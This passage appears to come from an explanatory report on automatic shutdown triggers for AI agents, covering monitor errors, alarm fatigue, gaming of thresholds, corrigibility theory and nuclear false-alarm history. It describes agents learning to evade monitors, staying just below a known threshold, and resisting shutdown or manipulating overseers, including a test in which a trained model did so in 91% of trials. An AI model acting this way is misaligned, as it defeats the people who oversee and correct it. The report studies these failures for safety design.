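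The difficulty of the questions seems to explain little of why models fail together. When Kohli sorted the items by how much human annotators disagreed about them, difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. A likelier explanation is that some wrong answers look right to any model with similar training. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For a monitor, the equivalent might be an authorised security test, which every model trained on descriptions of attacks will rate as suspicious because it looks just like an attack.

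Shared errors also cause misses, especially if the monitor resembles the agent it watches. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as a judge overrates weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given that answer itself. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. If an agent misreads a user's message as permission to delete a folder, its monitor may therefore misread the message in the same way.

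The best remedy for monitors that fail together is to use different kinds of monitor. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of frontier models and of small open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the panel's value from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the small models were much less accurate, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for three frontier models from different companies. A company might do better by combining a model that reads the agent's commands with a probe on the agent's activations and a simple limit on how much data it can send out. These monitors have less reason to fail together, but the company would have to test them all on the same runs to find out whether they do.

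### The race between detection and harm

Even a correct alarm achieves nothing if the harm comes first. A halt works only when:

- time to detect + time to respond < time until the harm occurs

An agent can delete a database with one command, so a check is useful only if it finishes before the command runs. If an agent is slowly copying files to an outside server, someone may have hours to notice.

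Late halts also reduce a trigger's value. If only a share *q* of correct alarms lead to a halt in time, the average benefit of a correct alarm falls from *H* to *qH*. When *H* was 1,000 times *C*, halting at every alarm was clearly worthwhile. But if only one correct alarm in ten brings a halt in time, the 9 correct alarms save 900 times *C*, which is less than the 1,000 times *C* lost to false alarms, and the trigger is no longer worth having.

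Many ways of making a monitor more accurate also make it slower. A two-out-of-three vote has to wait for a second monitor to agree. A monitor that reads the whole session has better evidence than one that sees a single command, but gets it later. People take the longest. An agent that issues a command every ten seconds issues 180 in the half-hour that OpenAI's default-to-pause rule allows.

An automatic pause largely solves this problem, as long as it stops everything the agent has started. A slow investigation then only keeps the agent idle for longer. If the agent keeps running until a person responds, the outcome depends on how fast people answer alarms, which hospitals have measured.

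### Alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people hear so many alarms that they stop reacting to them properly. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 77 intensive-care beds over 31 days, including 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and found that 88.8% were false. Even true alarms often required no treatment. Of 168 correct alarms for one dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to warrant it.

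Drew and colleagues also describe a patient whose heart stopped in 2010 after repeated low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

Do the false alarms really slow people down, or are nurses just busy? Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, filmed 36 nurses looking after 40 children. Only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care, and 1.0% on an ordinary ward, needed any action. The researchers then compared how quickly nurses outside the room responded with how many needless alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours:

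| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30 to 79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model. The raw response times show how such delays could matter in an intensive care emergency that leaves ten minutes to act. After few needless alarms, nurses responded within 8 minutes at least three-quarters of the time. After 80 or more needless alarms, half of the responses took 16 minutes or longer, too late for such an emergency, although that group included only 27 alarms.

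The study was small and could not adjust for workload or for how ill the children were. A larger study by the same group found that needless alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The kind of alarm mattered much more. Nurses responded in 1.2 minutes to alarms for a lethal heart rhythm and in 10.4 minutes to others. They were also about twice as fast when the patient had already had an alarm that needed intervention.

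The nurses seem to have been sensibly estimating which alarms were likely to be real, so the idea that each false alarm makes a nurse a little slower for the next couple of hours is probably wrong or at least incomplete. Long-term exposure could still matter. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* quotes the researchers' suggestion that it may be more important than recent exposure, and nurses in their first year responded in about half the time that more experienced ones took. But experienced nurses may also just be better at telling which alarms can wait.

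This suggests that people who answer alerts about AI should be able to tell serious alerts from routine ones easily. An alert that an agent has switched off its own monitoring should look different from the day's fortieth warning about an unusual file name.

Laboratory evidence gives a more direct reason to worry about low precision. In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. Most students matched their responses to the odds, answering about a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. This is a poor strategy because, by the cost rule, if one alarm is worth answering, so is every other alarm with the same chance of being true.

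Nobody tested the students at a precision of 0.9%, but if people still matched their response rate to the precision, they would answer about 9 of the 1,009 alarms and most likely miss every dangerous run. With two independent votes out of three and a precision of 76%, they would answer about three-quarters of the alarms and catch 7 of the 10 dangerous runs. Precision therefore matters even when the cost rule favours halting at every alarm, because people may not keep following the rule when most alarms are false.

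Fatigue affects the person who decides whether to restart the system, but it can't delay the halt itself, which is automatic. Someone who approves every restart without looking will be right about 1,000 times out of 1,009, and may go months without learning of a mistake. Eventually the people who depend on the system may want to remove the trigger altogether. Ye warns that frequent false trips in industrial plants destroy operators' trust in a safety system, and that operators may bypass it, sometimes permanently.

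## How a trigger can be gamed, and designs meant to prevent it

Tests measure a monitor's error rates before anyone has adapted to it. Once a trigger is in use, the AI agent, the company's staff and outsiders may all have reasons to change how often it fires.

An agent can have a reason to avoid the trigger without anything like a fear of death, because a halt leaves its task unfinished. If training rewards finished tasks, ways of working that happen to avoid the monitor will earn more reward, and training will strengthen them. Developers can penalise the agent whenever the trigger fires during training, which will make it fire less often. But they may not be able to tell whether the agent has given up the dangerous behaviour or learned a version that the monitor misses.

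Staff lose work when the trigger fires. A team whose experiments halt twice a week will ask for a higher threshold or an exemption, and each request may be reasonable, since most alarms are false. If the company grants these requests for a year, the trigger may cover very little. A company that logs only overrides would not notice, because nobody has cancelled a halt. It should log every change to the threshold and leave those changes to people whose work isn't interrupted by halts.

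Outsiders may want the trigger to fire when nothing is wrong. A competitor could gain from stopping a company's AI sales agent on a busy day, much as traders can gain by anticipating a stock market halt. An attacker might set off so many false alarms that staff ignore a real one. A rule that pauses the system unless staff decide otherwise by a deadline is especially exposed, because an outsider only has to keep them unsure until then.

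Cryptographic signatures help against forged stop requests. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes tests in which an agent that receives a shutdown request can have the request's signature checked before deciding what to do. But signatures don't protect against someone deliberately provoking a genuine alarm. Keeping the halt small is better protection against that, since there is little to gain from causing a two-minute pause.

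### Known and secret thresholds

Suppose an agent gets more done by cutting corners, but each corner it cuts raises its suspicion score. If the trigger fires at 60 and the agent can learn this, it does best by staying just below 60, where its behaviour may be almost as harmful as at 60. The alarms also become less informative, because people and agents who deliberately push the limit stay under it, so a larger share of the remaining alarms come from those who crossed it by accident.

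Now suppose the threshold is secret and equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80. The agent gains its score if the trigger doesn't fire and nothing if it does. At a score of 60, it has an even chance of being halted, so its average gain is 30. At 50 the average gain is 37.5, and at 40, where the agent is safe from a halt, the gain is 40. The agent therefore does best at 40, so secrecy has reduced its corner-cutting by a third, although the average threshold is still 60.

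This works less well against an agent with one big aim. If a single action with a score of 70 were worth 200, the agent would take the risk, because a one in four chance of getting away with it gives an average gain of 50.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. Honest users and agents can't avoid a limit they don't know, and outsiders can't check whether a company has kept a promise whose terms are secret. The threshold may not stay secret either, because staff know it and each halt gives a clue to where it is.

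A reasonable compromise is to publish which behaviours the trigger covers and what happens when it fires, but show the exact scores only to an auditor. Tax authorities similarly publish the rules but don't announce whose returns they will examine.

Neither openness nor secrecy helps if nobody thought to look for the behaviour. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that someone must explicitly specify a tripwire's condition. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, adds that people may not know what to look for or how, especially if the AI wishes to avoid detection. Some researchers have therefore tried to design AI systems that would have no reason to avoid being shut down. These designs don't address gaming by staff or outsiders, but they could matter a great deal for gaming by the AI itself, since some current models have resisted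 shutdown in artificial tests.

### The off-switch game

A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to protect its off switch. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, examines what would happen if the robot's goal were instead to satisfy a particular person's preferences, but it was unsure what they were.

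The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, who knows *U*. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can switch it off or let it go ahead. The payoffs, which are the same for both of them, are:

| Robot's choice | Person switches it off | Person lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | *U* | *U* |
| Propose and wait | 0 | *U* |
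| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The top row is the same in both columns because a robot that acts without asking has bypassed the switch.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that *U* is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the person will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. Waiting therefore beats the best alternative by 4. In general, for a person who always chooses correctly:

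- advantage of waiting = the smaller of E[*U* | *U* > 0] × Pr(*U* > 0) and E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × Pr(*U* < 0)

In the example, these are 6 and 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is zero only when the robot is sure whether the action is good or bad. So an unsure robot has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The result weakens when the person makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whatever *U* is, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, so the robot should wait only if *e* is below 40%. A robot that was 95% sure the action was good should wait only if *e* were below 5%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a more realistic person, who errs mostly when little is at stake, and find a similar tradeoff. They give the example of a self-driving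 car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the child switch it off.

Making the robot very unsure about *U* would make it defer more but also make it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. If there were other sources, the robot might do better to disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself.

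Later work found more exceptions. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the person and the AI each see only part of the situation, the AI may avoid shutdown even if they have the same payoffs and the person is fully rational. Some measures that seem likely to help, such as providing more information, can make this worse.

The off-switch game describes a person's decision better than an automatic trigger. The robot defers because the person's decision is informative. If the switch were pressed at random, waiting would never be better than the robot's own best choice. A trigger with a precision of 0.9% is more informative than a random switch, but an agent often has information that its monitor lacks, such as why it opened a file, and may discount the alarm. Even an agent that gives weight to the alarm will accept the halt only if it estimates that the possible harm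 is large enough to justify stopping, so it has to share its designers' estimate of the harm as well as their aim of avoiding it.

### Utility indifference

Another approach is to compensate the AI for shutting down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagines someone with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of betrayal. If the AI cares about the outcome, it has a reason to take control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong proposed making it indifferent.

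Let *U*ₙ be the AI's utility function for normal work and *U*ₛ its utility function for shutting down. The AI's overall utility is then:

- *U*ₙ, if nobody presses the shutdown button
- *U*ₛ + θ, if somebody does, where θ = max E[*U*ₙ] − max E[*U*ₛ]

If the AI expects 100 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, the bonus θ is 100, so it expects the same total either way. If the bonus were only 80, the AI would be willing to give up as much as 20 to prevent the button press, and if it were 150, the AI would try to get someone to press the button.

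In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, including by switching it off. They wanted an AI that shuts down safely when someone presses its shutdown button, has no incentive to cause or prevent the press, and passes the same behaviour on to any new systems it builds. None of the utility functions they examined had been shown to meet all of these requirements.

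One problem, explained in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), is that an AI with the right compensation behaves as if it were certain that it will never shut down. It therefore has no incentive to preserve its ability to respond to the button. If the wire to the button were in the way of its work, it might cut it without any wish to escape. It would also make long-term investments even when it was very likely to shut down before they paid off.

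Soares and colleagues identified a stranger failure called managing the news. Suppose a project has an even chance of being worth 100 or nothing, so the AI expects 50. The AI arranges for someone to press the shutdown button whenever the project fails. The project is then worth 100 in every case where nobody presses the button. The compensation for a press is based on those cases, so it also rises to 100. The AI now expects 100 whether the project succeeds or fails, even though it has only arranged to be shut down when the news is bad. The same reasoning can lead it to resist shutdown when the news is good.

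Small changes to the set-up can also affect whether an AI lets people shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) tested a simple version in which the AI's reward for shutting down equals the reward it would expect on reaching the point where people could press the button. When avoiding that point slightly reduced the AI's expected reward, it let people shut it down. In a slightly less favourable case, it bypassed the button, and nothing the people did could produce a good result.

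### Incomplete preferences

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) argues that the difficulty comes from an assumption about preferences. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. One condition is that preferences are complete, which roughly means that an agent with no preference between two options will acquire one if either gets slightly better. For example, an agent that doesn't mind whether it shuts down today or tomorrow would prefer tomorrow if tomorrow offered slightly more.

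People often have preferences that no set of numerical scores can represent. Someone may choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and still choose at random when the mint has chocolate chips, even though they always prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Pistachio would need the same score as both kinds of mint, which is impossible if mint with chips scores higher than plain mint.

Thornley wants AI agents to have preferences between futures in which they shut down at the same time, but none between futures in which they shut down at different times, however good or bad those futures are. Having no preference here means that the agent chooses between them at random.

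In practice an agent can rarely choose its shutdown time outright, and can only make some times more likely. Thornley argues that, with a few further conditions, the agent will compare its options separately for each shutdown time and ignore how likely each time is. Writing *l* for the shutdown time and *u* for the agent's utility:

- an ordinary agent picks the option *X* with the highest sum of Pr(*l* | *X*) × *u*(*X* | *l*)
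- Thornley's agent picks the option *X* with the highest sum of *u*(*X* | *l*)

His example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. It can allow a shutdown, or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it:

| Shutdown time | Paperclips if it allows shutdown | Paperclips if it resists |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 (90% likely) | 0 (10% likely) |
| Late | 3 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) |

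An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and 1.2 from allowing it. Thornley's agent allows the shutdown because doing so gives one more paperclip in each row. As long as resisting uses up some resources, the agent will never have reason to resist, even though it has been taught to care only about paperclips. The proposal is therefore a useful safeguard if other attempts to give an AI good aims have failed.

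An agent that doesn't mind shutting down won't be deterred by the threat of shutdown. Thornley gives the example of an agent that makes money for its user. Honest work earns $1 now and almost certainly lets the agent earn another $100 later. Stealing earns $2 now but makes an early shutdown 99% likely. The agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether it shuts down early or late. Thornley replies that people can at least shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. A trigger would still stop such an agent. Because it doesn't mind shutting down, the agent would also have no reason to spend effort showing that an alarm was false.

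*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method meant to keep agents from favoring a particular shutdown time. Agents collected coins in small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. The training reduced the reward for repeatedly choosing the same shutdown time and kept the agents from remembering their earlier choices, so the best strategy was to choose a time at random and then collect the most valuable coins they could before shutdown. The agents learned to do this fairly well in grids they hadn't seen before. A small language model trained this way, given 1,000 written versions of the task, chose the longer run 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, and always took the best coin. A conventionally trained model chose the longer run every time.

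Cullen and colleagues then gave the language model 100 chances to influence a human overseer in order to avoid shutdown. The conventionally trained model did so 91% of the time. The specially trained one did so 47% of the time, which is lower but still about what a coin toss would produce. According to Thornley's theory, the agent should never give up anything to influence the overseer. The specially trained model seems to have learned the random choices that its training rewarded, but not the restraint that is supposed to follow from them.

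Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the method makes agents less useful. In a game where a longer run offers more coins, the trained agent chooses at random between the long run and the short one, however many coins it gives up. Thornley's theory does let an agent invest when it can't be sure how long it will run, for example by giving up $1 now for $3 later. But the agent wouldn't spend anything to avoid a mistaken shutdown, even one its users would have paid to prevent.

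Thorstad also doubts that the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest, since they describe an agent that nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it but drops it when told to. He argues that an urgent request from a person is evidence that something is wrong, and that an agent that cares about people's wishes should take it seriously. That may be true of many agents, but Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't care about them. Thorstad's argument applies better to a person giving reasons than to an automatic trigger, which may give none.

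*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* raises the worry that an agent with incomplete preferences may act as if it had completed them. Suppose the button is unpressed in outcomes A and B, and the agent prefers A to B but has no preference between either of them and an outcome where the button is pressed. It could commit to causing the press in some cases that would otherwise lead to B, and to preventing it in an equal number of other cases so that they lead to A. The overall chance of a press would stay the same, but the agent would decide when it happened, which would defeat the button's purpose.

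Thornley replied that this process can create new preferences but can't reverse existing ones, and his agent already prefers allowing a shutdown over using resources to resist it. He accepts that his agents would sometimes manage the news, for example by building a robot in advance to resist shutdown for them if a coin lands heads. He expects this to be rare because such arrangements use up resources.

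### AI that wants to shut down

The most direct way to stop an AI from resisting shutdown is to make shutdown its goal. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* showed that, if death counts as zero reward, a certain kind of idealised agent can seek death when its rewards are negative and avoid it when they are positive. But an AI with shutdown as its goal will switch itself off if it can and never get any work done, as *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes.

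In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose giving an AI the goal of being shut down as a safety feature. Under normal conditions the AI can't reach its off button, so it does its assigned work. If it becomes capable enough to escape its developers' control, it uses that ability to shut itself down, which acts as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities.

Soares and colleagues objected that a shutdown-seeking AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson think this problem is not so serious. It would become much more serious if the AI also had an ordinary behavioural trigger, because the surest way to get shut down would then be to do what the trigger forbids. A shutdown-seeking AI needs a harmless way to reach the button that is easier than any harmful way.

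Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes putting one sandbox inside another. The AI works in the inner sandbox and communicates with people through a restricted channel, such as text messages. A simple, reliable off button sits between the inner and outer walls. The developers make the outer wall as strong as they can but the inner wall weak, so that an AI with any ability that would worry them can also get through the inner wall.

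If developers worry about the AI gaining open access to the web, for example, they can set up a web page that opens the inner sandbox when the AI visits it, and tell the AI about the page. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what other people are thinking, since solving these should be easier than manipulating a real person. The AI's main goal is to press the button. If it can't, its second goal is to help people with their tasks, so a model too weak to get out still does useful work.

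Conitzer calls this button a tripwire that the AI wants to set off. The AI has no reason to hide a dangerous ability, since it can use that ability to set off the tripwire. Nobody has to notice the danger or decide to act on it. Developers can add the button to a system that already has other safeguards.

Conitzer himself raises most of the objections. The AI might shut down ungracefully, in the extreme case by blowing up the world, or it might first create other powerful AI systems to make sure that it stays off. Rewarding it for pressing the button doesn't entirely solve this, because it might find a way to press the button without shutting down, and then gather resources to keep pressing it. Conitzer suggests giving the AI the goal of pressing the button and thereby shutting down.

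The AI might also delay shutdown, either to make the world more favourable to its shutdown plan or, if training has taught it to complete every objective it receives, to finish its second goal before pressing the button. It might also spend time looking for a way to shut itself down instead of working, though Conitzer expects developers to be able to make it give up after a short attempt.

Even a design that works for years can cause a problem, because people might come to rely on the AI for something essential before it solves a puzzle and switches itself off. They may not be able to fall back on an older model, because if the solution came from a widely publicised discovery, the older model could also use it and switch itself off. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

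He also sets out what it would take to prove that the design prevents dangerous AI:

- every dangerous level of ability lies above a lower level that is enough to get out of the inner sandbox
- developers test a model between those two levels before they build anything stronger
- that model presses the button immediately
- people then stop building stronger models

Suppose ability could be measured on a single scale, where a model that scores 80 can get out of the inner sandbox and reach the button, and a model that scores 100 is dangerous. If one model scores 75 and the next scores 110, the first model that can reach the button is already dangerous. Real abilities don't fit on one scale, so the developers would have to make sure that models can reach the button before they become dangerous for every dangerous ability, including ones the developers hadn't thought of.

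The last condition depends entirely on people. After the AI shuts itself down, its developers could study what happened before deciding whether to continue. But they could also strengthen the inner sandbox, make the button harder to reach and switch the AI back on the same day, which would make the failsafe pointless. Conitzer worries that competing developers would do this repeatedly, each accepting a little more risk than the last, until a model could get through the outer wall too. As with any halt, the company would need to commit in advance to conditions for restarting, for example by promising not to move the button until an outside body agreed that the ability was harmless.

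## False alarms in nuclear early warning

Nuclear early-warning systems watch for incoming missiles and alert the people who can order a response. Like the monitor in a shutdown trigger, they have to detect a very rare event very quickly. They have sometimes reported attacks that weren't happening, and people rather than software then decided what to do.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how the American system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars then tracked the missile. The data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which analysed it and sent the results to three other command posts: the Pentagon's command centre, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers. All three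 also received some data directly from the satellites and from a radar used to detect submarine-launched missiles, so they could compare it with NORAD's analysis.

When something looked unusual, duty officers at the command posts held a conference call. More serious alarms brought in more senior people:

| Conference | Purpose | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Discuss a harmless event or a change to the sensors | 3,703 |
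| Missile display, possible threat | Evaluate a detection that might threaten North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Bring in senior officers and start protecting the forces | 4 |
| Missile attack | Bring in the president | 0 |

The satellites had to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also picked up other sources of heat. Officers held about seven missile display conferences a day, and about one in a thousand alarms went as far as a threat assessment. NORAD told senators that its equipment sent out false information perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records. The number of false alarms depends on what counts as one. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (Brzezinski, 1978), President Carter's national security adviser counted only seven since 1960.

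Two of the four threat assessments concerned real objects: part of an old rocket falling out of orbit and a missile from a Soviet training exercise. The other two came from NORAD's own computers.

### Test data shown as an attack, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack got into NORAD's live warning system. NORAD's displays showed a mass missile attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines, and the system automatically passed the data on to the other command posts.

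*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a set of White House papers, includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation of the alarm to President Carter. Within a minute, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally but had not detected any missiles, which didn't fit a real attack. The officers held a threat assessment conference and concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm was false.

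According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), nobody raised the alert level of the nuclear forces, but ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post for nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring overall, because people had overridden the computer's mistake. But Carter wrote on his copy of Brown's explanation that this was "a serious mistake and should have been reported to me immediately", according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*. Another White House official complained that it was impossible to tell from the explanation what had happened.

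NORAD never fully determined what caused the false alarm, and its commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD had already known that testing software on the live system was risky and had asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the false alarm, the military spent $16 million on a separate test facility, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office.

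### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In 1980 a 46-cent chip in NORAD's communications equipment began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos.

The first sign came on 28 May, when SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the reserve centre's showed 9,000. Nobody took any alert action, though NORAD began to investigate. The next failure, in the early hours of 3 June, lasted much longer. The times below come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) and from a reconstruction in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023):

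- At the start, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD told SAC that it had no sign of any launch.
- After about 2 minutes, SAC ordered its bomber crews to board their planes and start the engines. The display then cleared, and SAC told the crews to turn the engines off but stay on board.
- After 6 minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 land-based missiles.
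- After 12 minutes, the Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon afterwards it showed 220 land-based ones, all of which had supposedly already landed.
- After 24 minutes, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference.
- After 26 minutes, a flying command post took off in the Pacific.
- After 32 minutes the conference ended, and a minute later SAC ended its alert.

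Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also set off procedures for protecting the forces, so the plane took off. It stayed in the air for several hours, even though NORAD had already judged the information false.

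NORAD then added software to catch the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. On 6 June the fault returned and the new software missed it. SAC started its bombers' engines again, even though NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays. The conference ended within about four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

After that, NORAD switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software. It also changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like attack warnings, and installed a display of what it was sending to the other posts, which it couldn't see before. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that a permanent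 telephone line between the centres would also help people override false warnings faster.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States was in no way close to starting a nuclear war during the false alarms. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both judgments can be true, because sending bombers into the air by mistake would have been a premature reaction but still several decisions away from an attack. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might lead someone to ignore a real warning.

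### The Petrov incident, September 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker that received the alarm. According to *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), Petrov thought it made no sense for the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He found no visual confirmation of a launch and reported to his superiors that the alarm was false.

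Petrov was right that the alarm was false, but he couldn't be sure for about 23 minutes, by which time the missiles would have landed. A satellite had registered sunlight reflected from cloud tops as a launch. The Soviet software had a filter for such reflections, but it failed, according to RFE/RL. Petrov's superiors praised him at first and later reprimanded him for errors in his logbook.

Petrov showed good judgment, but *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) gives reasons to doubt that a different report would have led to war, despite the common claim that he saved the world. An alarm had to pass through several command centres before it reached the country's leaders. If they believed it, they could issue a preliminary command, which made it physically possible to send a launch order but did not launch anything. They would then normally wait for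 nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and even then they could choose not to respond. Chatham House therefore describes Petrov's decision as calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command.

There is much less evidence about that night than about the American cases. Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, says that documents about Soviet accidents hardly exist and that most information comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack, but nobody can check this.

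### Perimeter

Soviet leaders could risk waiting for explosions only if their forces could still retaliate afterwards. An American attack might kill the leaders or cut them off from the missiles. Perimeter, a backup for that case, used special command missiles to transmit launch orders to missile silos, bypassing the rest of the chain of command.

Podvig gives three conditions for a reserve command post to order a launch:

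- the leadership had already issued the preliminary command
- the post had confirmed nuclear explosions
- the post had established that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were lost.

Accounts of these conditions come mainly from books by specialists, including Valery Yarynich's *C3* (2003), rather than from published Soviet orders. Journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) describes a system in which a few officers in a deep bunker would launch the command missiles. Nobody outside Russia seems to know exactly how much freedom those officers had.

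"Dead Hand" often refers to a fully automatic version, which would launch once the conditions were met, perhaps without any person involved. Soviet documents cited by Podvig show that officials in the 1980s discussed turning on an automatic mode during a crisis and telling the enemy about it, which would have made the system resemble Kahn's doomsday machine. The idea didn't win enough support, and the system never ran in that mode. Other details rest only on Podvig's 2002 interview with Gennady Khromov, including that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

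Perimeter probably made it easier for Soviet leaders to wait. A leader who expects retaliation to be possible even after his death has less reason to fire on an ambiguous alarm. But a preliminary command sent by mistake would have removed one of the barriers to a launch.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a research rocket launched from Norway to study the northern lights. On radar it looked much like a Trident II, a missile that American submarines carry, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Norway had announced the launch a month earlier, but the message never reached the officers watching the radar.

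Smithsonian Magazine reports that the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who received the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear launch, consulted his advisers and concluded that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The rocket fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch. It is unclear how quickly the Russians recognised that it was harmless, though Russia Matters notes that, according to some American accounts, they did so within minutes.

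Some writers call this incident the closest the world has come to an accidental nuclear war. The BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026) quotes Peter Pry, a military adviser, as saying that no leader of a nuclear power had ever before opened a nuclear briefcase in response to what seemed a real threat. But Podvig rated the incident's seriousness three out of ten and suggested that officials might have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the following day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, said there had been no danger at all.

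Russia has never officially disclosed the details of the incident, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, although the Russian military said the system had stopped the alarm at the right time. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how leaders behave under pressure. It is better evidence of a more ordinary failure, in which a warning that would have explained the launch didn't reach the people who needed it.

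### Can safeguards cause accidents?

In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that used dangerous technology with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. These high-reliability theorists argued that good organisation can make up for the weaknesses of people and machines. In their view, leaders have to put safety first, important equipment and people need backups, staff close to a problem need the authority to act, and everyone has to keep training and learning from mistakes.

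Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested this view against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. Each safeguard adds parts that can fail or interact with others in ways nobody planned. Backups can also hide faults and encourage people to take more risks.

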